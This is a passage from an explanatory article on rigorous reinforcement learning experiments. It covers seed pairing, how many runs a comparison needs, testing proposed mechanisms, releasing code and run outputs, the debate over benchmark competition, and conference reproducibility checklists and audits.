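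Deep RL comparisons may gain much less from pairing than Sharma's did. Sharma's two programs differed only slightly and tended to settle into the same kind of tax regime under the same seed. In the Breakout experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, agents with identical algorithms and starting weights still ended far apart once the game itself was random. Researchers can estimate ρ, the correlation between paired scores, from a pilot. If it is negative, pairing increases the noise.

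Pairing also needs separate random number generators for the agent and the environment. Patterson and colleagues describe two agents that share one global seed but have networks of different sizes. Initializing the larger network draws more random numbers, so the environment starts in a different state and the runs are no longer paired.

Pooling tasks can save more. If the claim concerns the average gain over ten tasks, the runs on all ten count towards one estimate.

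| Design, four versions on ten tasks | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conclusion for each task | 640 | 1,760 | 3,960 |
| The same, paired, with ρ = 0.5 | 320 | 880 | 2,000 |
| One conclusion about the ten-task average | 80 | 200 | 400 |

The pooled design gives little information about any single task, and researchers can't generalize its result to other tasks unless they account for how much the gain varies between tasks. If the true gain varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, ten tasks are enough to establish a general gain only if that gain is at least about 4.4 points, however many seeds the researchers run per task. Establishing a general gain of 2 points would take about 50 tasks.

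The number of runs the four-version design needs also depends on the question. Estimating the idea's effect, averaged over versions with and without the code changes, takes half as many runs as the first row of the table. Showing that the idea's effect depends on the code changes takes twice as many as that row, so a four-version study with too few runs is likely to miss this interaction.

Lowering the spread also reduces the number of runs needed, which depends on the square of the spread. In Verma's experiments, a 4-bit number format cut the spread to about a third and the required runs from 56 to about 7, but the conclusion then applies to training in that format. The spread also differs between tasks. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports that ten seeds narrowed the interval to about 5% on its easiest tasks and 30% on its hardest, so extra runs are most useful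 on those.

### Step 6: Measure the mechanism as well as the score

A higher score does not confirm the proposed explanation for it. Q-Prop learned faster than TRPO, but not because its gradient estimates were less noisy.

The measurement should match the stated mechanism. Patterson and colleagues give the example of an extra training signal that supposedly keeps a network's internal representation from collapsing into a few directions. The researcher would track how many directions the representation uses during training, in agents with and without the signal.

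A stronger test is to replace the mechanism with another way of producing the same effect. If a method works by reducing gradient noise, a larger batch should give the comparison method much of the same benefit. If the gap stays the same when the noise is equal, the explanation is probably wrong.

### Step 7: Release the code and every run's output

Tucker and colleagues could trace three gains because the code was public, but they could not check the fourth method. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, cite an attempt to replicate 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, so the difference probably overstates how much their help mattered.

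The release should include each run's scores, the library versions and, for language models, every answer. Other researchers can then pair the runs, compute a different average or find an error in the scoring. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) collects such records for standard algorithms, so others don't have to re-run them. Re-running a released program repeats any bugs in it, so the release does not replace the independent check in step 2.

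### Careful experiments or better benchmarks

Few teams have the computing power for 3,960 runs, and researchers disagree about what to do instead. Patterson and colleagues argue that a team that can't run a sound Atari experiment should run a different one, just as a laboratory that can afford only one rat should not publish a study of rats. They favour small tasks built around a single question. Baird's counterexample, for instance, has only seven states but shows that a standard method of learning values can diverge when it learns from another policy's experience. The argument depends on lessons from small tasks carrying over to large networks, which researchers have to check each time.

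Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, doubt that sound benchmarking is computationally feasible. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks, then simulated 1,000 studies at each of several sizes. They concluded that bootstrap intervals are unreliable below about 100 runs per algorithm and task, and that finding the best algorithm can take 1,000 or more. Highly cited papers have used one, three or five runs, so reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computing.

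These numbers are much larger than the 16 runs calculated above because Jordan and colleagues ranked eight algorithms at once and corrected for 112 pairings of algorithm and task, so each interval needed a confidence level of about 99.96%. A team that tests one change against one comparison method needs far fewer runs. Their results are more a reason to ask narrow questions than to give up on benchmarking.

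They propose "scientific testing", which means running experiments to learn how an algorithm works. In one example, they compared exploration methods in a small maze with a nearby goal worth 5 points and a farther one worth 10. They measured each agent's return and how close its value estimates came to the optimal values in every state. Methods that restarted the agent in rarely visited places improved its behaviour across more of the maze, which the return alone would not have shown. Of the 144 experimental RL papers they surveyed from NeurIPS 2022, 91% included benchmarks and 35% included scientific tests.

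Castro is concerned about a "formalism-implementation gap" between the mathematics in papers and the programs researchers run. Papers define algorithms for a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the current state contains everything relevant to the future. The Atari agent usually sees four processed screens, which may leave out relevant information, and its rewards are clipped, so it cannot tell 1 point from 1,000. A theorem about the model may therefore not apply to the program. Castro asks researchers to state how the model corresponds to the program, to tune on different games from those they report, and to analyse games one by one. In Castro's tests, the ranking of deep Q-learning and Rainbow changed with the choice of games.

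Castro, who advises relying less on aggregates, also co-authored the paper that introduced an improved aggregate, the interquartile mean, to Atari 100k. His advice conflicts with pooling tasks to save compute, since separate conclusions for ten tasks take about eight to ten times as much compute as one about their average. One compromise is to test the average as the main claim and treat the per-game results as leads for further experiments.

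### The case for benchmark races

Competition on benchmarks has also produced methods that work. Deep Q-learning reached superhuman scores on many Atari games after about 38 days of play per game, and by 2023 an agent called BBF did so with under two hours. PPO became popular because of its benchmark scores. In offline RL, the gap between scores of 2 and 72 on the largest humanoid maze is too large for random seeds to explain. Someone who needs a working system may not care which of its parts produced the gain.

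Patterson and colleagues agree that when no existing method can solve a problem, showing that a new one can is a result in itself, even with few comparison methods. Their objection applies later, when many methods do moderately well and researchers compete for small gains. They quote the operations researcher John Hooker, who compared this to trying to learn structural engineering from bridge-building competitions alone. Castro notes that most successful real-world uses of RL still needed a team of experts, which suggests that winning benchmarks has not made the methods easy to transfer.

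### What checklists and reproducibility programmes changed

To improve research practice, NeurIPS introduced a code submission policy, a reproducibility checklist and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers in 2019. Pineau and colleagues report that about 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their first submission, and that at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. Reviewers reported receiving code in 5,298 cases, looking at it in 2,255 and finding it useful in 1,315. Papers with code received higher review scores, but this may be because stronger teams are more likely to share code.

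Checklists seem to improve reporting. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklist responses from language-processing conferences and found that authors reported hyperparameters and summary statistics more often after the checklist was introduced. Authors promised public code for only 46% of submissions. Reviewers rated those submissions 8% higher for reproducibility, the largest difference for any checklist item.

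*Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) reports the share of papers with public training code at major conferences. At ICCV, a computer vision conference, the share rose from 40% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 35% in 2025.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution", since an author who invented results could complete one as easily as anyone else. Reproduction programmes check more than checklists do. The yearly Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge became an official track at NeurIPS 2026, according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026). Auditors have also begun to use AI agents, as in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), which cites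 a Hugging Face report on reproducing 2,200 papers from one conference.

Reproduction that takes less computing time will catch missing code and wrong numbers, but it will not by itself catch an under-tuned comparison method, because the released code will reproduce the unfair comparison along with the gain. To catch that, an audit would have to use its computing time to retune the comparison method.
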